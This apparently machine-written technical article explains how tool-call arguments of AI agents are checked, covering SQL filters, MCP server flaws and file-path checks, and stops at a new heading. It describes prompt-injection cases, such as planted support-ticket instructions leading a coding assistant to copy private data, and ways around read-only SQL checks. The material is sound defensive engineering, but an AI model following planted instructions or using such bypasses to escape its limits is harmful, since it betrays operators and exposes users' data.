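# Filtering the tool calls of AI agents: SQL, file path, shell command and URL checks, and what they cost

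## What a tool call is and why its arguments are checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a support bot that looks up orders. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments (the values the tool works on). Some arguments are inert, such as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but others go to an interpreter, a program that acts on the text. A query goes to a database engine, a path to a file system, a command to a shell (the program that runs typed commands), and a web address to a web client.

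Filtering tool calls means checking the model's output before the interpreter runs it, to block harmful queries, paths, commands and addresses. Many of the techniques come from web security, where programmers have long had to deal with hostile text in form fields. The checks depend on where the text is sent, since text that is harmless to a database can be dangerous to a shell. They also take time and memory, which matters for a program that may make hundreds of calls in one task.

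### One call from request to interpreter

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, trace a harmless call from end to end. The call is to a tool that converts a web page to Markdown, a plain-text format. The tool runs on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers.

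Before the user asks for anything, the server registers the tool by sending the agent a name (`webpage-to-markdown`), a one-line description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. This tool takes one required string called `url`. The model receives the name, description and schema as part of its input, but not the tool's code. When the user asks for the front page of a news site as a Markdown file, the model picks the tool and sets `url` to the site's address.

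At this point nothing has happened on the network. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model's response contains the tool name and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a text format for named values), and the application extracts the arguments and runs the operation. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same division of work. The agent framework, the ordinary software around the model, forwards the call to the server. The server's code passes the address to a web client, and the operating system opens the connection. When the page comes back, the server converts it and the result enters the model's input, where it may lead to another call.

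A check can be made at each of these handovers, the earliest while the model is generating text. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model, token by token, to output that fits the schema. This guarantees that `url` is present and is a string, but the string could still be the address of an internal payroll server. The setting restricts content only where the schema lists every permitted value, which is possible for currencies or regions but not for the whole web. OpenAI also offers custom tools that take free text, so they have no fields for a schema to constrain.

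The next place to check a call is the agent framework. It has both the user's request and the proposed call, so it is the natural place to compare the two or ask a person to approve the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that client software show users a call's inputs before sending it and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. A check in the framework covers only the calls that pass through it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them.

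An organisation with many agents can route their calls through a gateway, a relay that applies the same rules to all of them. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* gives the example of a rule that a payment must stay below an approved amount, which administrators can change without touching the tool's code. Recent changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) make gateways easier to build. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July, web request headers now include the names of methods and tools, and the specification lets a tool's author mark individual arguments to be copied there too. The gateway can then read them without parsing the message body. Only arguments that are strings, whole numbers or true-or-false values can be copied, and the check works only if the server acts on the same value that the header carried.

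The tool server's code defines what an argument is for, such as whether the server will fetch an address or only store it. The specification therefore places the main duty on servers, which "MUST" validate all tool inputs. The protocol does not enforce this rule, and Shi and colleagues observe that existing agents in effect leave the defence to the model.

The interpreter and the operating system can apply further limits after the server's checks. A database account can have permission to read but not to write. A web client can refuse to connect to internal addresses, and the operating system can confine the whole server to one folder, a short list of network destinations and a fixed amount of memory. These controls act on the operation rather than the text that describes it, so they work even when an earlier check misread the text. But they don't take the user's request into account, so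 the operating system treats deleting a file the user wanted gone the same as deleting one the user needed.

### Why the arguments count as untrusted

Prompt injection is one reason not to trust a tool call's arguments, even though the operator chose the model that wrote them. A prompt injection is text in something the model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The news page in the example might contain an instruction for AI assistants to fetch a second page and include it. If the model follows that instruction, the second call will be as well formed as the first, and nothing in it will show that the instruction came from the page.

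Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, describe this as a flow in two directions. On the request side, arguments pass from the model into sensitive operations. On the return side, outside content passes through tool results back into the model's input, where it can shape the next set of arguments. A read-only tool can therefore supply text that ends up in a shell. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on the tool-execution layer to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", where the principal is the party the agent acts for. Chu sorted the papers alone, and the result may be this uniform partly because of how they were sorted.

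Arguments are also checked because a model can make mistakes without any attacker involved. It can get a folder's name wrong, or leave out the condition that limits a database update to one customer, so that the update changes every row. AWS warns that bad inputs can reach tools "through ordinary reasoning, not just through unauthorized callers", and lists validating user input but not model output as a common mistake.

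A filter doesn't need to distinguish errors from attacks to block them, but the difference matters a lot when measuring how well it works. Errors occur more or less at random, and a crude rule will stop many of them, whereas an attacker can try different wordings until one passes. Even a year of stopping errors therefore doesn't show that a filter can stop an attack.

### The vocabulary of checking

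Suppose a shop's staff ask their AI agent to find a customer called O'Brien. Database queries put text values between apostrophes, so the apostrophe in the name can end the value early. The database engine may then read "Brien" as part of the command, and the query breaks even though nobody meant any harm.

*Sanitising* an argument means changing it so that it becomes harmless to its interpreter. Deleting the apostrophe, for instance, lets the query run, but it then looks for a customer called OBrien. *Escaping* is a more careful form of sanitising that keeps the character and marks it as data. In standard SQL, the language of database queries, the program doubles the apostrophe, and the engine reads the pair as one apostrophe inside the name. *Validating* means accepting or refusing the argument without changing it. A rule that names may contain only letters would refuse O'Brien. This is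 a false refusal, a harmless call that the filter blocks. *Parameterising* means sending the query with a placeholder for the name and sending the name separately. The engine therefore cannot mistake the name for code, and O'Brien goes through unchanged.

*Canonicalising* an argument means converting its variant spellings to one standard form. The same name can arrive with a straight or a curly apostrophe, in capitals or in small letters. This conversion has to happen before the check. If a filter looks for straight apostrophes and a later step converts curly ones to straight ones, the engine receives a different string from the one the filter approved. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, draw the same lesson from a faulty path check in a real server: the check has to work on the form of the path that the underlying tool will use.

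A rule can be an *allowlist*, which permits only what is on it, or a *denylist*, which refuses only what is on it. For customer names, the allowlist might contain letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes, and the denylist might contain the semicolon. Both lists will be incomplete, but an allowlist's gaps are easier to notice. If it omits accented letters, a customer with an accent in her name is refused and complains. When a denylist lets through something its author never thought of, quite possibly nobody notices.

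Deleting a forbidden pattern is weaker than refusing the input that contains it. For example, if a filter deletes "ab" wherever it appears, it removes the two middle letters of "aabb" and leaves "ab". Repeating the deletion until nothing changes would fix this case, but the result would still be a string that neither the user nor the model wrote, and a later step might alter it again. A filter that refuses any input containing "ab" would reject "aabb" and pass nothing on.

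Refusal also suits agents better than it suited web forms. MCP lets the server report a failed check as an error in the tool's result so that the model can correct the argument and try again. If the filter silently deletes the apostrophe instead, the model doesn't learn that anything was wrong, and the shop's agent would report that no customer called O'Brien exists.

### How often tool servers fail to check

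A separate filter is useful because many tool servers do not validate their inputs, although the specification requires it. In July 2026, Shi and colleagues at Tongji University published a study of 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. Of these flaws, 27 are command injection, in which part of an argument becomes part of a shell command. Nine are path traversal, in which a path leads out of the folder where the tool should stay. Three are server-side request forgery (SSRF), which makes a server fetch an address that the requester could not or should not reach. Two are SQL injection, the database counterpart of command injection, and two are injection of program code. Security researchers call these 43 flaws taint-style because untrusted text reaches a sensitive operation without an effective check. The other ten involve access control and a trick with domain names.

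Forty of the 53 flaws take effect at tool invocation, after the model has filled in the arguments. An argument filter runs at this stage, so it has a chance to block attacks that use these flaws, though it would not necessarily have stopped all forty.

The study's repair figures are another reason for outside help. Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to repair the flaws they fixed, and unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Of 41 repaired cases, four were still exploitable. Four is a small number to generalise from, and Shi and colleagues use the difficulty of code repairs to argue for their own defence, SpellSmith, which rewrites tool descriptions. But repairs also fail outside MCP. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for the JavaScript platform Node.js, found 94 security advisories whose test exploit still worked on the version listed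 as patched. Some of those advisories may have recorded the wrong version number. When the researchers tried the newest release of each package, the exploit still worked in two, each with more than 500,000 downloads a week.

He and colleagues reported a smaller count in November 2026. They searched the CVE database, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and ended with 24 validated records. They identified poor input validation as a cause in 18 of them. Command injection was again the most common category, with seven cases, followed by path traversal with five and remote code execution with four. SQL injection and SSRF did not appear as categories.

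The two studies drew on nearly the same records, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both searched public vulnerability records for "MCP" up to February 2026; Shi and colleagues got 116 hits and He and colleagues 119. Shi and colleagues kept 35 flaws in open-source servers and added 18 from the issue pages of 100 popular GitHub projects. Most of those 18 would never appear in a search of CVE records. He and colleagues kept 24 flaws, of which only 11 are in servers, eight are in client software and five are in SDKs, the shared libraries from which developers build both.

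Much of the gap must come from how the records were sorted. "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare, so He and colleagues kept a record only if its description explicitly mentioned MCP in an AI context. That rule excludes irrelevant records, but it probably also excludes real cases with terse descriptions. A comparison with another list suggests that it does. Hou and colleagues assembled 32 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities from several public sources. Of these, 28 have CVE numbers from 2025, a year that the search by He and colleagues covers in full, but only five of those 28 are among the 24.

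The choice of which software to count changes the ranking of vulnerabilities as well as the total. The dataset of He and colleagues contains seven command injections, two of them in servers, and five path traversals, all in servers. Counting only servers therefore puts path traversal ahead, the reverse of the Tongji result. The numbers are too small to give either order much weight.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an audit published in August 2026, ran automated tests against 414 MCP servers on the public internet and filed 68 reportable vulnerabilities after checking them by hand. Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, the standard way of granting access by token. Some of these used a password-like key instead, so the figure overstates how many were fully open. In the one scan that recorded open access, 106 of 464 servers offered tools without requiring any credential.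 A stranger can call those tools directly, bypassing any checks in an agent framework.

Hou and colleagues searched source code instead. Their program, MCP-BiFlow, analysed 15,452 server repositories, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of them. The four counts look like this side by side:

| | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
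| Unit | reported flaws in servers | CVE records for servers, clients and SDKs | confirmed paths in server code | live servers flagged by automated tests |
| Command or code injection | 29 | 11 | 111 | 38, including SQL |
| Path traversal | 9 | 5 | 0 | 24 |
| SSRF | 3 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| SQL or other query injection | 2 | 0 | 5 | counted above |

Injection into a shell or a program ranks first in every column, and that result seems reliable. The ranking of the other flaws depends on the method. SSRF is rare among reported flaws but almost as common as command injection in Padilla's audit, which excluded servers that run locally on a user's own machine. Local servers often wrap command-line programs, while hosted services are more likely to fetch URLs, so the difference may well be real, but it may also come from the tests. Padilla worked alone and did not measure the false-positive rate. Excluding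 authentication, the audit's categories add up to 275 flags, compared with 68 filed vulnerabilities.

None of the columns gives the share of MCP servers that are flawed. The first two have no denominator. Hou and colleagues give one, but they reviewed only the highest-risk findings and applied strict criteria, so 87 in 15,452 is a minimum. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), another scanning project, shows how much a count depends on whether someone has looked. Of the 130 vulnerable servers in its test collection, the project found 67 itself, and the other 63 were already public.

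Developers could in principle find these flaws before release with a static scanner, a program that reads source code and traces where outside text can flow. In May 2026 Hou and colleagues tried four existing scanners on their 32 known cases. CodeQL found one, Semgrep eight, Snyk Code ten and MCPScan 11, while MCP-BiFlow found 30. MCPScan was built for MCP servers, but several of the cases were outside its scope.

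The main obstacle is that a scanner must first identify where outside text enters the program. Web frameworks declare these entry points in a few standard ways, but MCP servers do not. Hou and colleagues inspected 100 Python servers, of which 54 declared their tools in the simplest form, and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers, of which only 30 did. A scanner that misses the entry point treats the argument as the program's own data and reports nothing. Scanners missed other flaws because the argument passed through several helper functions before reaching the shell or the file system.

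The makers of the winning tool ran the comparison, and they used CodeQL's default rules, which a security team could extend. The test set contained only vulnerable code, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. In the large scan, reviewers rejected 431 of MCP-BiFlow's 549 candidate findings as false alarms. Even so, a clean report from a standard scanner is weak evidence that a tool server checks its arguments.

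A filter in front of the server appeals to someone who runs other people's tool servers, because it needs neither the source code nor the maintainer's help. But it is still code that tries to recognise bad arguments. Shi and colleagues classed 17 of the 41 repairs they examined as sanitisation, which is the same job done inside the server by people who knew what the tool would do with the text.

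## Checking SQL queries

Either a programmer writes an agent's SQL query in advance and the model only fills in values, such as a customer's name, or the model writes the whole query. Parameterising the query prevents injection in the first case but not in the second, because the model then supplies the code as well as the data.

### Filling in a value

The lookup for O'Brien could use the fixed query `SELECT id, city FROM customers WHERE name = ?`. The question mark is the placeholder, and the database engine determines the query's structure before filling in the name.

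Some tool servers still paste the value into the query text. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database engine, did this. Developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025, and Anthropic did not plan to patch it because the server was only a demonstration. Trend Micro recommends placeholders, but its suggested patch also accepts the query text from the caller, so the placeholders protect only the values that the model sends separately. The patch blocks second statements by refusing any query that contains a semicolon, so it would also refuse a search for a customer note with a semicolon in it.

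Placeholders can't stand for table or column names. If the model may choose which table to list, the program has to put that name into the query text, so it should first check the name against an allowlist. Values can also arrive by routes a developer overlooks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) records an injection flaw in a MySQL server where the hostile text arrived through a resource's address rather than the query tool.

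A server can also omit a general query tool. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) proposes small sets of tools such as `customer_account_summary`, each backed by a parameterised query that a person has reviewed. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a product built on a similar idea, which offers agents defined business objects with access rules for each role and does not reveal the database's layout.

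Fixed tools can improve accuracy too. Bogliolo gave four small models, with three to eight billion parameters, 17 tasks on a film-rental database. The models scored 0.939 on average with five purpose-built tools and 0.666 when they wrote their own SQL. They scored only 0.605 with tools that mirrored the tables, so fixed queries alone didn't produce the gain. Bogliolo also wrote the framework being tested, and the five tools suited the tasks well. Larger models write much better SQL, which would probably narrow the gap.

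Fixed queries are less flexible, because a question that no tool covers has to wait for an engineer. As a rule of thumb, Bogliolo expects a curated set of tools to handle the large majority of business requests, but didn't measure this. Fixed queries also don't restrict who can see the data. `customer_account_summary` takes a name, and parameterising stops the name from being run as code, but the tool will still return any customer's account to any user unless something else prevents it.

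### Four queries for testing a filter

When the model writes the whole query, a filter has to check all of it. Suppose the shop's agent should only read data, and customers who use it should see only their own records. Four harmless queries show most of the differences between filters.

One query string contains a lookup followed by an update that marks an order as shipped. Another is a SELECT that calls the PostgreSQL function `nextval` to get the next invoice number, which uses that number up. A third, from a clerk, requests customers in Cork or Galway and should be allowed to run. In the fourth, one customer's chatbot requests another customer's email address from a table that the chatbot may read.

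| Check, used alone | Lookup, then update | SELECT that uses up a number | Cork or Galway | Another customer's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| Keyword denylist | refused | runs unless the list names the function | runs unless the list includes OR | runs |
| Syntax tree with allowlist | refused, if the parser agrees with the engine | refused | runs | runs |
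| Query rewriting | runs | runs | runs | returns nothing |
| Read-only transaction | refused, unless the string ends the transaction | refused | runs | runs |
| Database role that may only read tables | refused | refused | runs | runs |
| Row-level security | depends on the policy for updates | runs | runs | returns nothing |

### Matching words

The simplest check accepts a query if its first word is SELECT. This catches many honest mistakes, since a query that deletes a row normally begins with DELETE. But it doesn't check any statements after the first. *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, describes an MCP server that checked for SELECT at the start of the string, although its PostgreSQL driver (the library that connects to the database) accepted several statements at once. Theory Delta's *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* (2026) reports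 that every SQLite server reviewed used a first-word check.

Analysts routinely use WITH to define an intermediate result at the start of a query, but in PostgreSQL and SQLite an update can also begin with WITH. Refusing it blocks ordinary reports, but accepting it lets some writes through.

A keyword denylist searches the whole string for words such as UPDATE and DROP, so it would catch the update behind the lookup. However, it misses anything its author left off the list. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin of 4 September, reports that the read-only mode of the company's own Postgres MCP server relied on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list omitted a function that changes database settings. An otherwise ordinary SELECT can call such a function.

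Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a second gap in the same validator. In read-only mode, the validator could let through a type of PostgreSQL statement that passes data to a program on the database host. The gap mattered only on self-managed databases where the server connected as a superuser or with the privilege to run programs. Version 1.1.7 of the server closed both gaps.

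Word matching fails in other ways too. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that comments inside a query could bypass the read-only check of the company's MySQL server. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki found that ProxySQL, a relay for MySQL databases, combined a weak keyword list with a connection that accepted several statements.

Adding more words to the list causes more false refusals. If the filter refuses DROP, a jeweller's agent can't search for drop earrings. OR is a particularly poor word to block. It became suspect because attackers typed it into web forms to add a condition that was always true, but it is ordinary syntax in a query the model writes from scratch. AEGIS, a filter for agents' tool calls, has blocked legitimate queries that contain OR.

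### Parsing the query

A parser uses the rules of SQL grammar to turn a query into a syntax tree. For the clerk's query, the tree starts with a SELECT statement that has three branches: the columns to return, the table to read and a condition. The condition is an OR with two comparisons under it, and the words "Cork" and "Galway" are constants at the ends of the branches.

A filter can walk through this tree and refuse anything not on its list of permitted statement types, grammatical elements and functions. OR is on the list, so the filter allows the clerk's query. In a search for drop earrings, "drop" is part of a constant, so the filter doesn't mistake it for a command. A second statement appears as a second tree, and `nextval` appears as a call to a function that isn't on the list.

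All this depends on the filter's parser and the database engine interpreting the string in the same way. They did not always do so in the AI assistant of pgAdmin, an administration program for PostgreSQL. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-12045*, the assistant originally ran model-written SQL in a read-only mode that a string with several statements could switch off. The developers then used the parser sqlparse to check that each string held exactly one statement. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), published on 31 July, reports that sqlparse and PostgreSQL could differ on where a quoted value ended, so the filter could treat a string as one SELECT when the engine would treat it as several statements.

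The repair took two attempts. The first was meant to make the database driver prepare each query, so that PostgreSQL would parse it before running it and reject any string with more than one statement. But under pgAdmin's default settings, the driver did not prepare the queries. The second attempt changed the relevant setting on the assistant's own connection, and a test against a live PostgreSQL 18 database confirmed that it now rejected the string. PostgreSQL itself now counts the statements, so a disagreement between two parsers no longer affects the count.

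A filter can parse a query correctly and still miss a dangerous function call if it skips part of the syntax tree. Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server, has a restricted mode that combines a syntax-tree allowlist with a read-only transaction. In September 2026, VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reported that the filter checked function names in most places but not in the FROM clause, where a query names its sources of data. PostgreSQL allows functions there too, including some that read files on the database host. The read-only transaction didn't block these reads because reading a file is not a write. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.2 out of 10, although it exposes files only if the server's database account has permission to read them.

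This gap is narrower and easier to close than those in the keyword lists, because the filter already had a list of permitted functions and only had to apply it everywhere. A safer design rejects every kind of tree element that has no check.

If the model's query reads from a view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table, the functions in the view's definition don't appear in the tree, so checking the tree misses their effects. The tree also doesn't show who is asking. An allowlist can exclude a whole table, but it treats a request for one customer's email address the same as a request for another's.

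### Rewriting the query

A filter can also change a query so that it covers only the rows the user may see. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, developed an early version for chatbots in 2023, when they were working with GPT-3.5. Their example concerns a user with the number 5 who may read only their own email address. If the model writes `SELECT email FROM users`, the filter parses the query, finds the table `users` and puts a smaller query in its place:

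```
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS own_row
```

The inner query returns a table with one row, and the outer query runs only on that row. Even if the model had written a query for every address, for the addresses in Cork, or for the first ten in alphabetical order, the result could not have included any address but user 5's.

Nesting matters when a query contains an OR, as the clerk's does. If a cruder filter added `AND user_id = 5` to the end of a query for customers in Cork or Galway, the query would return every customer in Cork, plus user 5 if that user lived in Galway, because SQL applies AND before OR. Brackets around the original condition would fix this particular query, but nesting avoids the problem by applying the restriction before the model's conditions.

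The filter has to replace every mention of a protected table, including those in subqueries and joins. In *Extending ResourceLink*, Frees (2025) recommends rewriting queries for databases that lack their own row restrictions, but warns that handling SQL dialects and complex subqueries requires sophisticated parsing. In Pedro and colleagues' version, the developer lists the sensitive tables and their conditions. A table the developer forgets is unprotected, so the list has the same weakness as a denylist.

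Rewriting can also mislead the model. If user 5 asks how many customers the shop has, the rewritten query returns a count of 1, and the agent may report that the shop has a single customer. Developers should therefore add a note, in the tool's description or alongside each result, that queries cover only the user's own records.

Pedro and colleagues tested their defences on a bookshop application with seven attacks. Rewriting the chatbot's SQL queries stopped the two attacks that read other people's data, as did loading the user's own data into the prompt so that the chatbot didn't need to query for it. Database permissions stopped the four that changed data. The remaining attack used text in the database to distort the chatbot's answer, and only a second model, which inspected query results, stopped it. The researchers considered that model a partial defence because planted text could mislead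 it too.

### Read-only transactions

A transaction is a group of statements that a database treats as one unit. PostgreSQL lets a program open a transaction as read-only. Until the transaction ends, PostgreSQL rejects any statement in it that would change stored data. The engine checks each operation as it runs, so the query's wording doesn't matter. For example, PostgreSQL rejects a call to `nextval` even though the query that makes it begins with SELECT.

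Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL ran each of the model's queries in a read-only transaction, then rolled the transaction back to undo any changes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (August 2025) explains how a query could escape the read-only transaction. The driver accepted several statements in one string, and one of them could end the transaction. Later statements then ran with all the privileges of the database account. When the server tried to roll back, PostgreSQL only returned a warning that no transaction was open.

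The repair was slow to reach users. The flawed version came out on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog Security Labs found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, a software company, received the patch on 9 April and fixed its own copy of the server that day. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but never released the corrected package. When Datadog published its study, people were still downloading the flawed package 21,000 times a week.

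Datadog's patch makes PostgreSQL prepare the query, which rules out a second statement. It also closes the connection after each call, so that a query that changes the connection's settings can't affect later calls. Servers usually reuse open connections for different calls, and even an account with very few privileges can change these settings. Datadog Security Labs showed that one caller could set a time limit so short that later queries on the same connection failed, even if they came from other users.

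Faults of this kind seem to be common. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, summarises tests that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published in July 2026. Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers, including MariaDB's official one, and traced them to incomplete denylists, failure to block additional statements, and values pasted into query text. On PostgreSQL, at least one combination of these flaws allowed code to run on the database host. Vivek's summary doesn't give the number of servers tested, so the failure rate is unknown. It also misdates Datadog's study by eight months, so its finer details may be unreliable.

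### Database roles and row-level security

A database role is an account, or a group of accounts, with a set of privileges. The owner can let a role read a table but not change it, and the engine enforces this whatever SQL it receives. An attacker can't escape the restriction by ending a transaction, because the restriction applies to the account. Pedro and colleagues suggest that an application keep two connections, one with read-only permissions for the chatbot and another with full permissions for everything else.

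AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the "strongest control". For read-only use, it advises granting the role permission to connect and to read the necessary schemas (groups of tables), and making its transactions read-only by default. The grants matter more than the default, since a PostgreSQL session can override that default.

Few server developers seem to follow this advice. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and setup instructions of 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. The instructions for 207 of them (81.5%) specified broader privileges than the operations in the code required. Those for 47 servers specified root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of these servers contained only statements that read or insert rows. One recommended a superuser account to read three metadata tables. These figures may overstate the excess, because a server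 with a general query tool can run statements that don't appear in its code.

Ordinary grants apply to whole tables or, in PostgreSQL, to columns. Row-level security also lets a table's owner restrict rows by attaching a condition to the table, for example that a row's customer number must match the current user's. The engine then applies the condition to every query. The effect resembles the query rewriting of Pedro and colleagues, but the engine can't miss a subquery or misparse a dialect. As with rewriting, nothing in the result shows that rows were left out, so the agent could still report that the shop has only one customer.

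The engine must also identify the current user, which is difficult if all users share one database account. The server often solves this by storing the customer's number in a connection setting, and the model should never supply that number. Vivek warns that the setting can persist into the next customer's query when connections are pooled, and recommends a form that expires with the transaction.

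Even then, a weakness remains when the model writes the whole query, because PostgreSQL lets an ordinary account change settings of this kind. A query could replace one customer's number with another's unless a filter stops it. The function missing from AWS's denylist was one that changes settings. Row-level security of this type therefore still depends on checking the query text. Giving each tenant (a user or company sharing the system) a separate database account removes that dependence, because the engine then identifies the user from the login. Frees describes this arrangement as particularly robust, but notes that it requires a separate connection pool for each tenant.

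Some database accounts, including superusers, bypass row-level security. Willison (2025) discusses a scenario in which a coding assistant connects to Supabase, a hosted database service, through such an account and reads instructions planted in a customer's support ticket. The assistant could then follow them and copy private data into the ticket, and the account's permissions would allow every step.

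### MAP: a limit on each server process

Roles work less well if several tool servers share an account. For example, if a reporting server and a maintenance server log in with the same password, a command to delete a table can't be traced to one of them from the login. A separate account for each server would solve this, but the operator may not control the accounts. In November 2026, Ma and colleagues published MAP, which they built to restrict each server process externally, without changing the server or the database.

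The operator assigns each process a ceiling, from lowest to highest: READONLY, WRITE or ADMIN. When the server starts, MAP recognises it by features such as its program name and command line, and stores its process number and ceiling in the kernel. From then on, a small program in the kernel examines each message just before the process sends it. If the sender has a ceiling, the message is going to a known database and it is a type of query message that MAP can decode, MAP copies up to 512 bytes of the SQL and looks at the leading keyword.

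SELECT counts as READONLY, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE count as WRITE. Commands that create, alter, empty or remove tables count as ADMIN, and so does any keyword that MAP doesn't recognise. If *C(m)* is the class of message *m* and *P(p)* is the ceiling of process *p*, the rule is:

Allow(*p*, *m*) if and only if *C(m)* ≤ *P(p)*

If the class is too high, the operating system reports that the send failed, and the message never reaches the database. The database still applies its own permissions to commands that pass.

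In a controlled test, MAP classified all 2,000 queries correctly. Ma and colleagues then ran MAP with the 123 servers from their sample that they could get to work. The instructions for 33 of these servers called for root or similar privileges. The legitimate operations they tried still worked, and MAP blocked every command above the assigned ceiling, including table deletions that the database account would have permitted. The check added an average of 28 microseconds per query.

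MAP's position is an advantage because an attacker who takes over the server process can't switch it off from there. However, MAP classifies SQL only by its first keyword. It counts a SELECT that calls a function with side effects as a read, and would do the same for a string with a lookup followed by an update. The controlled test varied capital letters and leading spaces, which don't present this problem. MAP also blocks some harmless queries. For example, it classifies a report that begins with WITH as unrecognised and refuses it to a read-only process.

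The prototype also lets through any message type that it can't decode. For PostgreSQL, it decodes only the simple query message, and prepared queries use a different type. A server that adopts Datadog's patch would therefore send its SQL in messages that MAP, as described, doesn't inspect. MAP probably couldn't inspect encrypted connections either, because the server encrypts each message before passing it to the operating system. Both problems look fixable, the first by adding another decoder, but until they are fixed, an operator can't assume that MAP checks a server's queries just because the server uses PostgreSQL.

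### Are database privileges the only real boundary?

Vivek argues that a role with read-only permissions is the one layer that fails safe, because the database refuses a write even if a faulty parser lets the query through. AWS similarly describes the read-only mode of its MySQL server as a "best-effort safeguard" and treats the database account's permissions as the effective boundary. The incidents of September 2026 support this view. The second gap in AWS's Postgres validator led to commands on the host only if the account had privileges that a reporting tool doesn't need, and the gap in Postgres MCP Pro exposed files under the same kind of condition, so a narrow role would have prevented the damage in both cases.

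But a role with permission only to read tables can sometimes still write to them. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call newly created functions, and some functions run with their owner's privileges. If the shop has such a function to record each product search, the role can add rows by calling it in a SELECT. The owner can withdraw the right to call the function, and a syntax-tree allowlist can block the call. A read-only transaction would also block the write, provided the query can't end the transaction.

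Privileges are also too coarse for many agents that need to write to a database. Permission to update a table's status column applies to every order in the table, and row-level security helps only if the user's identity determines which rows may be changed. A clerk may be allowed to change any order but have asked the agent to change just one, and neither the database engine nor the query's syntax tree contains that request. For routine changes, a fixed query that updates one order by its number is safer than a general SQL tool with a carefully limited role, because the query can't change more than one order, whatever value the model supplies.

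For an agent that needs free-form SQL, the sensible starting point is a database role with narrow permissions, with the database engine preparing each query so that a second statement is rejected. A parser-based allowlist is worth adding for functions and for private tables that the role can't exclude. It can also give the model a useful error message before the query runs. Once these are in place, a keyword list adds little, and it wrongly blocks harmless queries such as a search for "drop earrings".

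## Checking file paths

A file path is simpler than an SQL query because it only names a file and contains no commands. The filter has to work out which file the path names and whether the agent may use it. In path traversal, a path leads the tool to a file it shouldn't open. To prevent this, operators usually choose a permitted directory, called the root, and require every file the tool opens to be inside it.

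The check must apply to the file itself, not just the text of the path, because one file can have many paths. Suppose the shop's agent may work only in `/work/app`. The paths `notes.txt` and `docs/../notes.txt` lead to the same file there, because two dots stand for the parent directory. Symbolic links, which are directory entries that redirect to another path, give files additional paths.

Two dots in a path mean "parent directory" only when they form a whole component, the part between slashes. A check that refuses every path containing two dots would therefore block harmless names. Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, which documents the path checks in the protocol's official Python library, gives `1.0..2.0` as an example.

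### The check, step by step

A reliable check has five steps:

1. Decode the argument once, exactly as the tool will decode it.
2. Refuse absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and join any other path to the root.
3. Resolve all links and parent references in both the root and the joined path.
4. Split both results into components and accept the path only if it begins with all of the root's components.
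5. Open the very file that passed the check.

A path that arrives inside a URL has to be decoded, because URLs can write a space as `%20`. A file whose name contains the literal characters `%20` arrives as `%2520`, and decoding it once gives the right name. If the tool decodes the path again after the check, it gets a name with a space and opens a different file from the one the filter approved.

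Joining paths can also discard the root. In Python, joining `/work/app` to `/work/shared` gives `/work/shared`, because an absolute second part replaces the first. The Python library therefore refuses absolute parts, including Windows paths that begin with a drive letter and a colon. As a result, it occasionally refuses an argument that isn't a path, such as the identifier `x:y`. Anthropic's reference filesystem server accepts absolute paths and relies on the later comparison to reject any outside the root.

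The filter has to resolve links and parent references (`..`) in the same order as the operating system. Suppose `/work/app/latest` is a link to `/work/app/releases/12`. On Unix systems, `/work/app/latest/../notes.txt` leads to `/work/app/releases/notes.txt`, because the system follows the link before going up a level. According to *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), Windows cancels `latest/..` first and opens `/work/app/notes.txt`.

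For the comparison, let the resolved root have components *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and the resolved path have components *p*₁ to *p*ₘ. The rule is:

Accept if and only if *m* ≥ *n* and *p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*

### A sibling directory with a similar name

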